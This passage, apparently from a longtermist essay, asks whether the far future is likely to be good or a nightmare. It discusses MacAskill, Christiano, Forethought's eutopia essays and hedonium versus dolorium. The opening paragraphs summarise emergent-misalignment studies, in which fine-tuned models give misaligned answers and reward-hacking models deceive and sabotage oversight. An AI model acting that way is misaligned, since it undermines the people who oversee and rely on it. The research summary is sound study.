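The size of the effect varies widely. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data. Each gave 1,344 answers to unrelated questions, of which 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% respectively were misaligned. *Position* (2026) used two sets of training data with no malicious content, one about aesthetic preferences and the other about scatological ones. Of the coherent answers, 5.88% and 4.52% still counted as misaligned, compared with 4.01% in an earlier study that used deliberately bad code. Low rates like these may therefore have little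 to do with malice in the training data.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found that models with similar overall rates of bad behaviour could behave badly in very different ways. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 test items. Matched models trained on harmless answers to the same prompts showed almost no effect, so the change was not just a result of leading test questions. But two of the eight behaviours, making up facts and flattering the user, are faults without being signs of cruelty. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect also varied across questions. They could partly predict a model's later scores from its internal activity before the bad training, which suggests that some of the tendency was already there.

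Researchers also disagree about what causes emergent misalignment and how long it lasts. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises the original explanation, a "malicious persona" learned from the code, as vague. Wang and colleagues found that just 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first seemed to show an equally quick recovery, but much of it depended on the length of the answers in the training data. After equalising the lengths, the researchers could make the models misaligned, realign them and make them misaligned again.

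A model that changes this easily does not seem to have the kind of lasting aim that DiGiovanni expects a powerful AI to protect. Most of these tests scored separate answers to separate questions, but a test for lasting aims would have to check whether a system pursued the same goal across many tasks and resisted attempts to change it. Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the grading instead of doing the work. On real coding tasks, they found more deception and more sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment. Deception and sabotage seem more relevant to losing control of an AI than suggestions about robbing banks.

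None of the experiments tested whether a model would choose to cause suffering when it had nothing to gain, or to create minds in order to hurt them. A model that argues for wiping out humanity is recommending extinction, which is different from a nightmare future. A model that tells a user to electrocute himself may only be imitating a villain.

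## The argument that good intentions make good futures more likely

Sadists, fanatics and an AI with reversed values are frightening because they aim at suffering. Optimists reply that very few agents do. MacAskill makes this the centre of his case for hope in chapter 9 of *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a book in defence of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The argument goes roughly like this:

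1. Many agents seek what is good, for themselves or for others, as an end.
2. Very few agents seek what is bad as an end.
3. As agents gain power and knowledge, they get more of what they seek.
4. So the best possible futures are more likely than the worst.

MacAskill calls the best possible future "eutopia" and the worst "anti-eutopia". *On the prospects of longtermism* (Persson and Savulescu, 2024), a reply to the book, quotes his central claim that "people rarely produce bad things just because they are bad". He argues that most atrocities were side effects or means to other ends, and that even sadists may have acted partly to keep power or signal status. It is easier to explain how a universe of long, blissful lives could come about than a universe of misery, because many people would want the first and hardly anyone would be trying to create the second.

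None of this requires eutopia to be likely. *Is the future good in expectation?*, an EA Forum post by trish about a podcast interview with MacAskill, reports that he accepts that humanity may well squander its potential, and claims only that the truly worst society is much less plausible than the best. trish was not persuaded. One commenter was more hopeful, and imagined people as selfish as now but smarter, who benefit others in order to trade with them. But the commenter conceded that such people might still want factory-farmed meat, with torture as a by-product.

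The claim that few agents seek what is bad is also ambiguous. It may mean that almost nobody does something because it is bad. Persson and Savulescu grant this, and it is probably true. But a fanatic who wants an eternal hell for sinners thinks that punishing them is good, so the claim does not rule him out. It may instead mean that few people want others to suffer as an end, whatever they think of it morally. That would be much more reassuring, but the survey answers in favour of an eternal hell are weak evidence against it.

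### Lazy people and patient altruists

*An argument for why the future may be good* (West, 2017) relies less on human kindness. West had expected a bad future because Americans kill about ten billion farmed land animals a year, roughly thirty for each person. In 2014, another effective altruist changed his mind by arguing that people are generally lazy rather than evil, and put up with suffering when it saves them effort. If the most efficient solutions to most problems involve no suffering, technology will lead people to those solutions even if they care very little. Technology will also reduce the effort that kindness takes, and most people will make a small effort to be kind.

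West's examples are encouraging. Trucks replaced mules, and he thinks industrialisation helped to end American slavery by creating wealth without it. Some shoppers pay extra for chocolate made without slave labour, and no group pays extra for chocolate made with it. But machines can also make labour more valuable instead of replacing it. The cotton gin, which separated cotton fibre from its seeds, made slavery more profitable for American planters.

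The argument becomes weaker the more uses suffering has, a point granted in reply to a commenter on West's post who raised the worry about conscious characters in games. Even if West is right about efficiency, total suffering could grow. If the suffering caused by each unit of economic activity fell by 99% while the economy grew a thousandfold, total suffering would increase tenfold. West does not consider the argument a conclusive answer to worries about s-risks.

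In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano (2013) distinguishes two stories he often hears from optimists. In one, people who want the best for themselves bargain with each other and end up with a world that is good to live in. In the other, altruists use their influence to make the world good. Christiano spends most of the piece defending the second story. He doubts that selfish people would create large populations, or take care to give the next generation a happy temperament. They might fill the universe with machinery that feels nothing, or with joyless minds that crave survival. He thinks altruists would do so much better that they would create most of the future's value even with only 1% of its resources.

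He expects them to control much more than that, because he thinks selection favours whoever cares about the distant future. He argues that this hasn't happened so far because animals rarely plan backwards from a distant goal and parents cannot reliably pass on their values to their children. Machines might do both. Christiano guesses that a compromise between humanity's long-term values would be, judged by his own values, perhaps 10 times worse than following his own, but probably not 1,000 times worse.

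The point about the 1% also applies to fanatics, who could cause most of the suffering with a small share of resources. For the argument to hold, people who seek suffering must be a minority and must also control far fewer resources than altruists do.

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, tests Christiano's prediction with the replicator equation, which biologists and game theorists use to model how strategies spread:

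dx/dt = x × (f − F)

Here x is a group's share of the population, f is the rate at which its values spread, and F is the average rate across the population. A group's share grows as long as its values spread faster than average. Crawford starts with 1% far-sighted altruists, 0.2% fanatics and 98.8% people who don't care strongly about the distant future, and gives them rates of 1.5, 1.8 and 1. Without the fanatics, the altruists would eventually make up almost the whole population. With them, the altruists' share peaks at just over 20%, when the fanatics are already about half of the population.

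Crawford admits that no fanatical group is likely to keep such an advantage forever, but thinks it just as implausible that altruists would always spread faster than every fanatical group. Fanaticism has often spread quickly in frightened societies. Altruists who worry about the distant future may also hesitate to act drastically, because they know how badly it could turn out. These rates of spread are all guesses, so the model cannot predict who will win, but it shows that Christiano needs a reason to expect kindness to spread, not only patience.

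### What the record of progress measures

Optimists can also point to history. In *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, Anthis (2022) cites the declines in violence, oppression, disease and poverty, especially since the Enlightenment, as evidence for a good future, and names the psychologist Steven Pinker as the best-known writer on them. People's stated values have improved as well as their behaviour. Barnes's *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future*, a collection of reasons to expect a utopia or a dystopia by default, adds that people who said civilisation was declining have mostly been wrong.

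These trends are mainly about humans, and each looks different once animals are counted.

- **Violence.** The usual figures cover wars, murders and assaults on people. They leave out animals killed for meat.
- **Living standards.** Income measures what people can buy. Many people buy more meat as they grow richer, so the same growth that improves human lives can add to the number of animals on farms.
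- **Disease.** Medicine has saved a great many people. But West notes that the discovery of vitamins and antibiotics also let farmers keep chickens indoors for their whole lives, with an average of 67 square inches each.
- **Concern for outsiders.** Laws and attitudes have become kinder towards other races and nations, and towards some animals. This trend is the most relevant to the argument from intentions, since it is about what people want. But it measures how many people care, and not how many beings suffer.

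None of these trends covers wild animals, whose suffering humans mostly did not cause and have hardly begun to relieve.

The evidence is mixed even for humans. Anthis points out that Americans' reported happiness in the General Social Survey has changed little since 1972, apart from a dip during the Covid-19 pandemic. This counts against the idea that wealth keeps making people happier, but it doesn't show that their lives are bad, because happiness could have stayed level well above zero. Anthis also warns that people may have made some of their progress by taking on new risks, such as nuclear war.

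Anthis notes that moral progress has often had economic benefits, for instance when wider rights brought more workers into the economy. If people became kinder mainly for that reason, progress may stop at beings who have nothing to offer in return. The campaign against slavery suggests that it wasn't the only reason, since many abolitionists were free people who had little to gain. But unlike chickens, enslaved people could also rebel, escape and publish their stories.

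Anthis separates moral patients, whose lives can go well or badly, from agents, who can protect their own interests, for example by leaving a bad situation. If most future minds are both, the human record is encouraging, and the bargaining in Christiano's selfish story could work well. If most of them are as powerless as farmed animals, the record of farming is the better guide to their future.

### Harm that nobody intends

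Persson and Savulescu accept that people seek good more than bad, but deny that this makes a good future likely. They argue that harming is easier than helping. Anyone with a car could drive into a crowd today and kill or injure many people, but hardly anyone could go out and save as many. A body or an ecosystem works only if many parts work together, so damage to one part can ruin the whole. People also favour themselves and those close to them, so they will often do great harm to strangers to gain a small benefit. And since there are more ways for things to go wrong than right, their mistakes will usually make matters worse.

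Persson and Savulescu add that technology has produced weapons of mass destruction but nothing that could do a comparable amount of good. This seems too strong, since vaccines have saved hundreds of millions of lives. But making and delivering those vaccines took many people decades of work, whereas a few people could start a nuclear war.

Most of these examples are also better reasons to fear death or ruin than a nightmare future. Breaking a complex system usually destroys it, and a dead body feels nothing. Suffering that lasts for millions of years requires a system that works well enough to keep its victims alive or keep replacing them. Wild nature does this, and so does a farm, which the farmer maintains for other reasons. So the harms that should worry us most are by-products of things people want to maintain, not accidents like a car crash or a war.

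Barnes describes several ways in which outcomes could differ from what people want. Marketing, addictive products and tribal politics can make people act against their deeper values. If this happens often enough, corporations and political parties will shape the world as they compete for money and influence, even though all their members are human and few are malicious. This threatens the argument from intentions, because competition could strip away what people value even if they have good aims and growing power.

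AI could make this better or worse. It might allow persuasion tailored to each person, or give one ruler control of the future, whose wishes would probably be less moderate than the combined wishes of millions. But it might also give everyone a better education and a trusted adviser, and make it cheaper to look after other beings. Barnes also points out that kind people can sometimes outcompete ruthless ones, because they can more easily trust each other and avoid infighting.

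Some ordinary wishes also conflict with other people's welfare. A person who wants to be richer than his neighbours needs them to be poorer, and technology can't satisfy everyone who wants this. Barnes observes that for much of history people took pride in conquest, and that one way to prove you have conquered someone is to make him do what he doesn't want to do. This desire falls between selfishness and sadism, because the conqueror may not care whether his victim is in pain but would be less satisfied if the victim enjoyed obeying.

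A more optimistic commenter on Barnes's list argued that most bad values come from mistakes about facts or moral philosophy, which people will correct as they think more. Others doubted that these mistakes are innocent, because people often hold beliefs to show loyalty to a group. In the past, many people went constantly to church and avoided sceptics to protect their faith. Their descendants might ask AI systems to make their beliefs permanent, and gain status by doing so.

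### Whether present motives are any guide

The agnostic reply is that nobody knows enough about the distant future to be an optimist or a pessimist. Crawford argues that we have no principled way to assign precise probabilities to a good future, because it depends on a vast number of factors, many of them unknown, which affect one another. (Crawford also says that there are many ways for the future to go badly and not so many for it to go well, which sounds more like pessimism.)

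Human motives could change. Sympathy, shame and loyalty come from a particular evolutionary history, and people who can redesign their minds might keep or discard them. Suppose a generation edits out most of its anxiety, and this makes it slightly more reckless. Its members then choose the next edits with less fear of the consequences, and so do their successors. After a thousand rounds of edits, a twenty-first-century survey would be poor evidence of what anybody wants.

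I wouldn't follow this argument all the way to complete agnosticism.

A mind that can suffer will usually want its suffering to stop, however strange it is in other ways, so it seems fairly safe to claim that agents seek what is good for themselves. Concern for others, which powerless minds depend on, could disappear much more easily.

The agnostic reply also works best if values keep changing. MacAskill takes seriously the possibility of value lock-in, an event that makes one set of values persist for an extremely long time. If that happened this century, the present motives of whoever controlled the process would matter a great deal, but most people's wishes would count only if they had a say in it.

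### The futures between the extremes

Persson and Savulescu point out that even if eutopia is much more likely than anti-eutopia, the most likely future could still be a less extreme bad one. Chance and neglect would almost never produce the best or worst possible universe, so someone would have to aim for it. Intentions are therefore good evidence about the extremes, but much weaker evidence about the futures in between.

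An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Let eutopia be worth 100 and anti-eutopia −200, since MacAskill thinks the worst future would be worse than the best would be good. Suppose eutopia has a probability of 10% and anti-eutopia 0.1%. Together they contribute

0.1 × 100 − 0.001 × 200 = 9.8

to the expected value of the future. The remaining futures would have to average below about −11 to make the total negative. Now suppose both extremes are ten times less likely, at 1% and 0.01%. Eutopia is still a hundred times as likely as anti-eutopia, but together they contribute only 0.98, and the total is negative if the remaining futures average below about −1.

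MacAskill's own view in 2022 was closer to the second case. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, he thought the expected value of the future, if humanity survived, was less than 1% of what it could be, though he has since updated his view. If the expected value is that low, a civilisation that is pleasant for its citizens but slightly worse than nothing overall, because of the animals or digital workers it uses, matters more than either extreme.

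The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that power and knowledge get agents more of what they seek. This is plausible when agents want something specific and can control the result. But a farmer who wants cheap eggs can get them while his hens suffer, and more power may only get him more eggs. For the argument to cover such cases, people must also care enough about the hens to pay for their welfare, or the cheapest way to produce eggs must happen to be painless.

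The argument is less reassuring to people who care only about suffering, because the rarity of sadists matters to them but the better odds of eutopia don't.

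## How hard a utopia is to reach

Tomasik (2017) considers a utopia improbable even if human values of some sort control the far future. He says that this depends heavily on how broadly one defines "utopia", and that he has not thought about the question in great depth. Many transhumanists, by contrast, would expect a utopia if humans survived, kept control of their AI systems and mostly meant well.

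### Ideals that conflict

People want different things from a perfect society. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that some disagreements need not matter. If everyone wants to escape a paperclip maximiser but people disagree about pizza toppings, a well-designed AI would stop the maximiser and leave the toppings alone. Tomasik replies that many human values actively conflict. Some people would call a world without the freedom to do evil dystopian, while others would say that a world with this freedom cannot be a utopia. Nature lovers might want to simulate animals hunting each other, which would horrify anyone who thinks the simulated prey can feel. Some would want to fix a civilisation's values permanently so that nobody could erode them, which others would see as tyranny.

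How much these conflicts matter depends on the standard for a utopia. If it has to match everyone's ideals, a dispute about strip clubs (another of Tomasik's examples) rules it out. If it only has to be very good for nearly all who live in it, people can disapprove of their neighbours' habits and still have wonderful lives. The simulated prey are a harder case, because they would live in this future too.

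Tomasik thinks history is the strongest reason to doubt that we will reach a utopia. With perhaps a few small exceptions, no human society has been a utopia, and even a peaceful commune kills insects when its members dig the garden. People before democracy might have expected it to end tyranny, but money still buys influence and many voters are uninformed. The Internet spread knowledge, but it also spread malware and echo chambers. Since nothing so far has lived up to its ideal, he thinks anyone who predicts a utopia needs extraordinary arguments.

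The same record counts against a nightmare, at least for humans, since no extreme tyranny has ever controlled the whole world. History gives less reason for optimism about farmed and wild animals. The human record also comes from people with unmodified brains, who soon get used to good fortune and find something new to be unhappy about. Tomasik grants that future people might edit their minds to suffer much less, but he expects them to keep disagreeing.

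### Plenty and power

Tomasik doesn't think conflict would end even if technology made food, housing and medicine cheap for everyone. Middle-class people in rich countries already have most of what they need, and they still bully, envy and insult one another. He also doubts that scarcity would end, because some aims have no upper limit. A hedonistic utilitarian, who values only pleasure and the absence of pain, would like to turn as much matter as possible into happy computations. An egoist might want endless copies of himself. Those who wanted the most would keep acquiring resources until none were left, much like Hanson's colonists, unless a government stopped them, and some people would consider such a government dystopian.

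This kind of scarcity need not make anyone poor. If two groups each want the whole galaxy, they cannot both have it, even if all their members live in luxury. But they might fight over it, or multiply until each member has barely enough.

Even if humans control advanced AI, the people in charge may not share most people's ideals. Tomasik imagines the US military taking over the technology to preserve American supremacy and pressing other countries to adopt American values. He doesn't think this scenario is very likely, but he notes that authoritarian rule has been normal in much of history. Values could also drift. People today might endorse some of the changes if they heard the arguments for them, but other changes would come from evolutionary pressure or disorder.

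The best hope, in his view, is a compromise that most camps would consider not atrocious. He calls it a "pipe dream" to expect everyone's wishes to count equally. The rich and influential would have more say, as they do in today's democracies, and he expects whoever holds the most power when human-level AI arrives to keep it. A stable singleton might enforce such a compromise within thousands or millions of years, but he doubts its values would much resemble those on Earth today. The result would disappoint almost everyone, but it need not be a nightmare unless the compromise ignored beings with no bargaining power, such as digital workers.

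### A wonderful world with a hidden flaw

In a 2025 essay, Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that a future could seem wonderful to everyone in it and still achieve only a small part of what was possible. To measure this, they compare each future with a gamble. Extinction has a value of 0. A best feasible future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, has a value of 1. Any other future F has the value v for which

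F for certain is exactly as good as a probability v of the best feasible future and a probability 1 − v of extinction.

A mostly-great future has a value above 0.5, and a near-best future, or eutopia, has a value above 0.9. A coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction is better than a future worth 0.4, however pleasant that future is for the people in it. Someone can accept this ranking of outcomes and still think it would be wrong to stake everybody's lives on a coin toss.

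The essay's test case is a "common-sense utopia". At any one time, a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Forethought describes several errors that the inhabitants of this seemingly ideal world might never notice.

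A civilisation of happy people might still be far too small. If every happy life counts equally, a galaxy full of them could be billions of times better than a single solar system, though the people already living in the solar system would gain nothing from it. They might also be wrong about what makes a life go well. If only pleasant experience matters, their lives of friendship and achievement use up resources that could have supported far more bliss. But if knowledge and autonomy matter too, a civilisation of blissful machines would miss nearly everything of value.

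Digital minds are another obstacle to utopia. Owning them might be wrong even if they enjoy their work, but if they could vote, their fast-growing population might soon outvote humans. People could also care too little about later generations. A society that discounts the future by 2% a year values a happy year a thousand years from now at about one 400-millionth of a happy year today.

Since the invention of farming, most people have lived with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishment, and often even the victims did not see that these were wrong. Future people could plausibly overlook a serious error too. But almost nobody in the common-sense utopia suffers from its errors. It lacks extra happy lives, or goods that its citizens do not miss, so it could fall far short of the best feasible future without being anything like a nightmare.

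### Why small failures add up

A civilisation could also do fairly well in every respect and still miss most of the possible value. Suppose that the value of the future is the product of N factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each between 0 and 1:

V = x1 × x2 × … × xN.

If the value of the future is the product of five independent factors and each reaches 80%, the future achieves 0.8^5, or about 33%, of the possible value, so it is not mostly great. All five would have to reach about 87% for the total to be one half, and about 98% for it to be 90%. If four are perfect and the fifth is at 10%, the total is 10%. Forethought compares this to a person who has health, money and friends but also severe depression, and whose life may not go much better than average.

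In the essay's illustration, the value of the future is the product of five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average future has a value of only about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others has a value of 0.034, and only the top thousandth reach 0.48. If 0.48 is the best humanity can realistically hope for, a mostly-great future needs at least half that, 0.24, and only about 1.5% of futures reach it.

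These figures assume that the factors vary independently, but a civilisation wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably also do better at other things. If the five factors always rose and fell together, the average value would be about 17%, and about 13% of futures would be mostly great. Multiplying the factors is also a moral assumption. If beauty can partly make up for a lack of freedom, it may be better to average them, which would give a future with all five factors at 80% a value of 80%.

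A more basic limit is that the model cannot represent a future worse than extinction, because it scores each future as a product of numbers between 0 and 1, which is never negative. It can show how easily a civilisation might miss a utopia, but not how often a civilisation would create misery instead.

### How much of the universe a good future needs

Moral theories also disagree about whether there is a limit to how good a future can be. Suppose there is none, and twice as many happy lives are always twice as good. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a utopia that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. To achieve most of that value, a civilisation would have to use most of the galaxies. It would also have to use them in nearly the best way, if the best uses of matter and energy produce far more value than ordinary good ones.

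There is a little evidence that the best uses of resources are far better than typical ones. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) points out that our sense of brightness, loudness or weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasure may do the same. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about whether the best uses of resources are more than a thousand times as good as typical ones.

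They also report that, going by common sense alone, no future could be so good that a 0.1% chance of it, with extinction otherwise, would beat a guaranteed common-sense utopia. A bounded theory of value fits this intuition, because each additional good adds less as the total approaches a limit. As an example, let g be the number of star systems that each contain a common-sense utopia, and let the value be

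f(g) = g / (1 + g).

One such system has a value of 0.5, ten together have 0.91, and all 10^22 star systems within reach have almost exactly 1. A mostly-great future then looks easy to achieve.

Utopia is hard to reach again if a theory limits the value of the good and the bad separately, because a civilisation then has to eliminate virtually all suffering. If b is the number of star systems that are as bad as the others are good, the total value is f(g) − f(b). A single bad system among the 10^22 cuts the total from 1 to 0.5, and ten cut it to 0.09.

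A theory could instead subtract the bad from the good before applying f, which gives f(g − b). Ten bad systems would then make no noticeable difference. But a universe with equal numbers of good and bad systems would have a value of 0, and adding one good system would raise it to 0.5, a strangely large improvement for such a tiny change.

Forethought finds that utopia is an easy target only on this last kind of theory, which it considers implausible. Even then, the theory's limit must apply only to humanity's contribution. If the limit applies to the whole universe, aliens included, humanity can move the total only a tiny way along the curve. The curve is nearly straight over such a short distance, so reaching utopia requires almost as much scale on the bounded theory as on the unbounded one.

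Utopia can therefore be hard to reach under both bounded and unbounded theories, but for different reasons. Under an unbounded theory with an exchange rate of 1, a civilisation must be enormous to qualify, but it can still qualify with ten bad star systems. If a theory limits good and bad separately, a modest amount of happiness is enough, but a civilisation can fail because of those ten systems, which is closer to what people with suffering-focused views tend to feel.

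Someone who cannot choose between theories of value might average them. In Forethought's example, a person has equal credence in three theories, on which the common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8, for an average of 0.53. But this assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same size on all three theories. Other ways of comparing theories give more weight to the unbounded theory, the one with the 0.0001 value.

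### Agreeing on what is good

People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet engineers build aeroplanes. *Convergence and Compromise*, a companion essay from Forethought, considers whether future people might aim at the good in the same way. Most people with power would have to reach the correct view of what makes a future good and care enough to act on it.

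People widely agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, but these help with almost any goal, so the agreement may not last. For example, hedonists and people who value the satisfaction of desires both want to cure diseases. But once people can redesign minds, the hedonists might aim for undifferentiated bliss, which would leave hardly any desires to satisfy. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles.

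Superhuman AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and faulty reasoning, which may cause much of today's disagreement, but they could not make anyone want moral advice. Someone might ask an adviser how best to serve his religion or nation without ever asking whether he should. Wealth may not make people much more generous either. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield about $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that return.

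The prospects for agreement also depend on whether there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinions. If there are, careful thinkers might discover them, but the truth might be so strange or demanding that most people would rather ignore it. If there are none, everyone's reflection starts from their own preferences, and there is little reason to expect them all to reach the same conclusions. Even two classical utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. If their theory sets no upper limit on value, that disagreement might be enough for each to regard the other's utopia as a waste of nearly everything.

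### Trading between moral views

Forethought thinks partial agreement combined with trade is more promising. A rich collector can acquire most of the surviving Roman coins of one kind without owning much of the world's wealth, because he wants them more than their owners do. People with different moral views could trade in a similar way. If most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants as many happy lives as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted. People who care little about digital minds might also accept a small payment to treat them well.

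Trade works badly between groups that all want as much of the universe as they can get. If ten such groups have equal shares and none values what the others create, each gets 10% of what it wants, and none regards the future as mostly great. They could do better only by creating something that several of them value. A group that cares about bliss and one that cares about wisdom might agree to create beings who are blissful and wise. Groups with similar views may find this harder than groups with very different ones. Two religions with different gods cannot hold a service that satisfies both, though either might make a deal with environmentalists.

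A bargain also leaves out anyone without power. If a few people control everything, it may be that none of them has the best moral views. Majorities can forbid what a minority values most. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this to the bans on MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries, which a hedonist could see as bans on the best goods that money can buy.

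Threats like those between rival AI systems could do more damage, because they could turn a disappointing future into a terrible one. Suppose that 99% of all resources go to happy lives and 1% to carrying out threats, and that suffering is as cheap to produce as happiness. With an exchange rate of r, the value of the future is

0.99 − 0.01 × r.

This is 0.98 if r is 1, and slightly below zero if r is 100. Advanced AI might make unbreakable contracts possible, which would help honest traders, but the same technology might let blackmailers commit themselves to their threats. Forethought is unsure whether all sides would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

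Because of these arguments, MacAskill raised his estimate of how much of the possible value humanity will achieve if it survives. He went from less than 1% to nearly 10%, then settled on 5–10% after more analysis.

### Missing a utopia without reaching a nightmare

An estimate of 5–10% is an average that very different prospects can produce, so it does not necessarily predict misery. If the best feasible future is worth 1, an average of 0.055 could mean that humanity is certain to create a pleasant world worth 0.055. It could also mean that humanity has a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of one worth −0.05, which is slightly worse than nothing.

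In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse says that a future close to zero on this scale need not be barren. It could contain far more joy and freedom than all of history so far, and they would be real. He also explains that he and MacAskill left negative futures out of their essays to keep the argument focused, not because they think such futures are very unlikely.

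Bostrom has suggested that likely futures may fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, partly because a good enough civilisation might keep improving until it was nearly optimal. MacAskill and Assadi disagree, arguing that an immortal dictator could make his society almost any degree of good or bad, depending on what he wanted. They add that groups with different aims could divide up space, and the value of the future would then depend on how much space went to groups with good aims.

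A commenter on the EA Forum post *Against Maxipok* defends a weaker version of Bostrom's claim, in which most of the things that could permanently steer civilisation away from the best outcomes would leave it with less than 10% of the value it could have had. That still allows for a wide range of middling futures. On a theory that puts no upper limit on value, 10% of the possible value could mean 2 billion galaxies full of excellent lives.

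Even if a utopia is unlikely, a nightmare may be unlikely too. Conflicting ideals, unused galaxies and unequal bargains are reasons to expect a future worse than it could have been. A nightmare would also require someone to keep vast numbers of beings in misery, such as blackmailers who carry out their threats or owners who neglect digital workers. Estimating how likely that is requires separate evidence about what those people would want and what they could do.

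A high probability of utopia would not rule out a nightmare. The future Althaus and Gloor imagine could be very good for nearly everyone in it and still be a nightmare if severe suffering dominated the lives of its unhappy minority.

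## Whether the worst futures are as bad as the best are good

Probabilities alone cannot show whether the future is good in expectation, because the size of each future and the exchange rate matter too. If an empty universe counts as zero and only one good future and one bad one matter, the general formula for expected value reduces to

EV = p(good) × G − k × p(bad) × B.

G is the size of the good future (its total happiness), B is the size of the bad one (its total suffering), and k is the exchange rate, which earlier formulas wrote as r. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the good future has a probability of 20%, the bad one has a probability of 1%, and each has a size of 100. Then

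EV = 0.20 × 100 − k × 0.01 × 100 = 20 − k.

For a classical utilitarian, k is 1 and the expected value is 19. It becomes negative once k exceeds 20, and at k = 100 it is −80.

More generally, the expected value is negative when

k > [p(good) × G] / [p(bad) × B].

A mistake about how good or bad a future would be matters as much as a mistake about its probability. If the bad future contained ten times as much suffering as the good one contained happiness, the sign in the example would change at k = 2.

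David Althaus makes the same comparison in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, calling the left-hand side a person's N-ratio (N for normative) and the right-hand side their E-ratio (E for expected). He warns that both ratios depend on what the person counts as good and bad. A hedonistic utilitarian might expect a thousand times as much good as bad, and an AI that likes paperclips and hates spam might expect ten times as much bad as good, even though both predict the same future.

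### Hedonium and dolorium

Shulman, who imagined the race between the Eudaimonians and the Locusts, also made the best-known case that G and B could be about equally large. In Reflective Disequilibrium's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), he imagines "hedonium", computing hardware optimised to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and "dolorium", its counterpart for pain. If a civilisation spent even a modest part of a galaxy's energy on either, the result would swamp the feelings of all humans and animals, and probably those of computers built for other purposes. A hedonistic utilitarian could then estimate the galaxy's net pleasure as

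(energy spent on hedonium) × H − (energy spent on dolorium) × D,

where H is the pleasure that hedonium yields per joule and D is the pain that dolorium yields per joule. Shulman's default guess is that H = D. Pleasure and pain may both need access to conscious reflection and connections to memory and decision-making, and he sees no reason why one should need more of these than the other.

The worst pains people feel seem stronger than the best pleasures, which suggests that the worst futures could be more bad than the best are good. Shulman thinks evolution explains the gap between pain and pleasure. A deadly injury deprives an animal of all the offspring it might still have had, whereas a single mating adds only a few, so natural selection made the injury hurt more than the mating pleases. Someone building hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, would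 not need to ration pleasure to steer an animal's behaviour. Pleasures much more intense than any human has felt may therefore be possible.

If H = D, a classical utilitarian only needs civilisations to make moderately more hedonium than dolorium. Shulman thinks quite weak benevolence could achieve this, or even some people's selfish wish to turn themselves into hedonium.

A commenter, Gwern, objected that far more arrangements of matter are deadly than healthy, so pleasure may be harder to create and maintain than pain. Shulman replied that evolution tied pain to bodily damage, but designers of artificial minds need not do the same. Gwern answered that if a mind has wishes about the outside world and accurate information about it, somebody must put that world in order to satisfy the mind. This seems right, but hedonium could be cut off from the outside world.

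Many people, however, would not want a universe of isolated bliss. Althaus observes that under many moral views a blissful computer program has no positive value, while under most views suffering is among the worst things. For someone who values love, knowledge and friendship, dolorium still adds to B even though hedonium adds nothing to G. Shulman's argument therefore supports equal sizes for G and B mainly for people who think pleasure is the only good.

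Another commenter on the post argued that the amounts of hedonium and dolorium would tend to rise and fall together. Competition would select against using resources to make either, and powerful groups that wanted to create bliss would attract threats to create agony. In the next comment, someone asked whether such threats would be more common than promises of extreme pleasure offered as part of a bargain.

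### What a unit of pleasure is

Simon Knutsson (2017) doubts that the claim H = D has a clear meaning. He asks readers to imagine a unit of fear, the "fearon", and a unit of pride, the "pridon". Nobody can say which takes more energy to produce until somebody explains what one unit of each is, and he thinks pleasure and pain raise much the same problem.

Some philosophers define the unit of pleasure or pain as a just noticeable difference, the smallest change a subject can detect. People could perhaps report such differences in an experiment on moderate pleasures. It is much less clear what would count as one for a fish, let alone for a block of optimised hardware. It might seem like cheating to build a machine that accumulates as many of these differences as possible, because it could score very highly without suffering especially severely.

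Knutsson also distinguishes efficiency from intensity. A joule might produce one overwhelming pleasure or a thousand faint ones, and hedonium would be whichever gave the larger total. So even if H = D, the worst possible pain could be much more intense than the best possible pleasure. Calling a pleasure and a pain "equally intense" requires a way to compare their strength, and counting units per joule doesn't provide one.

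Finally, H and D do not include the cost of producing the hardware and software. Dolorium could be cheaper or easier to make than hedonium even if both ran equally efficiently. A sadist or blackmailer with modest skills might then succeed where a benevolent engineer failed. But if optimists are right about what people want, far more engineers would be working on hedonium than on dolorium.

In *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, Moen offers a partial answer to Knutsson, arguing that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension along which experiences vary. If he is right, it is meaningful to put them on one scale, but we would still need to find the zero point and work out how much energy it takes to move a given distance in each direction.

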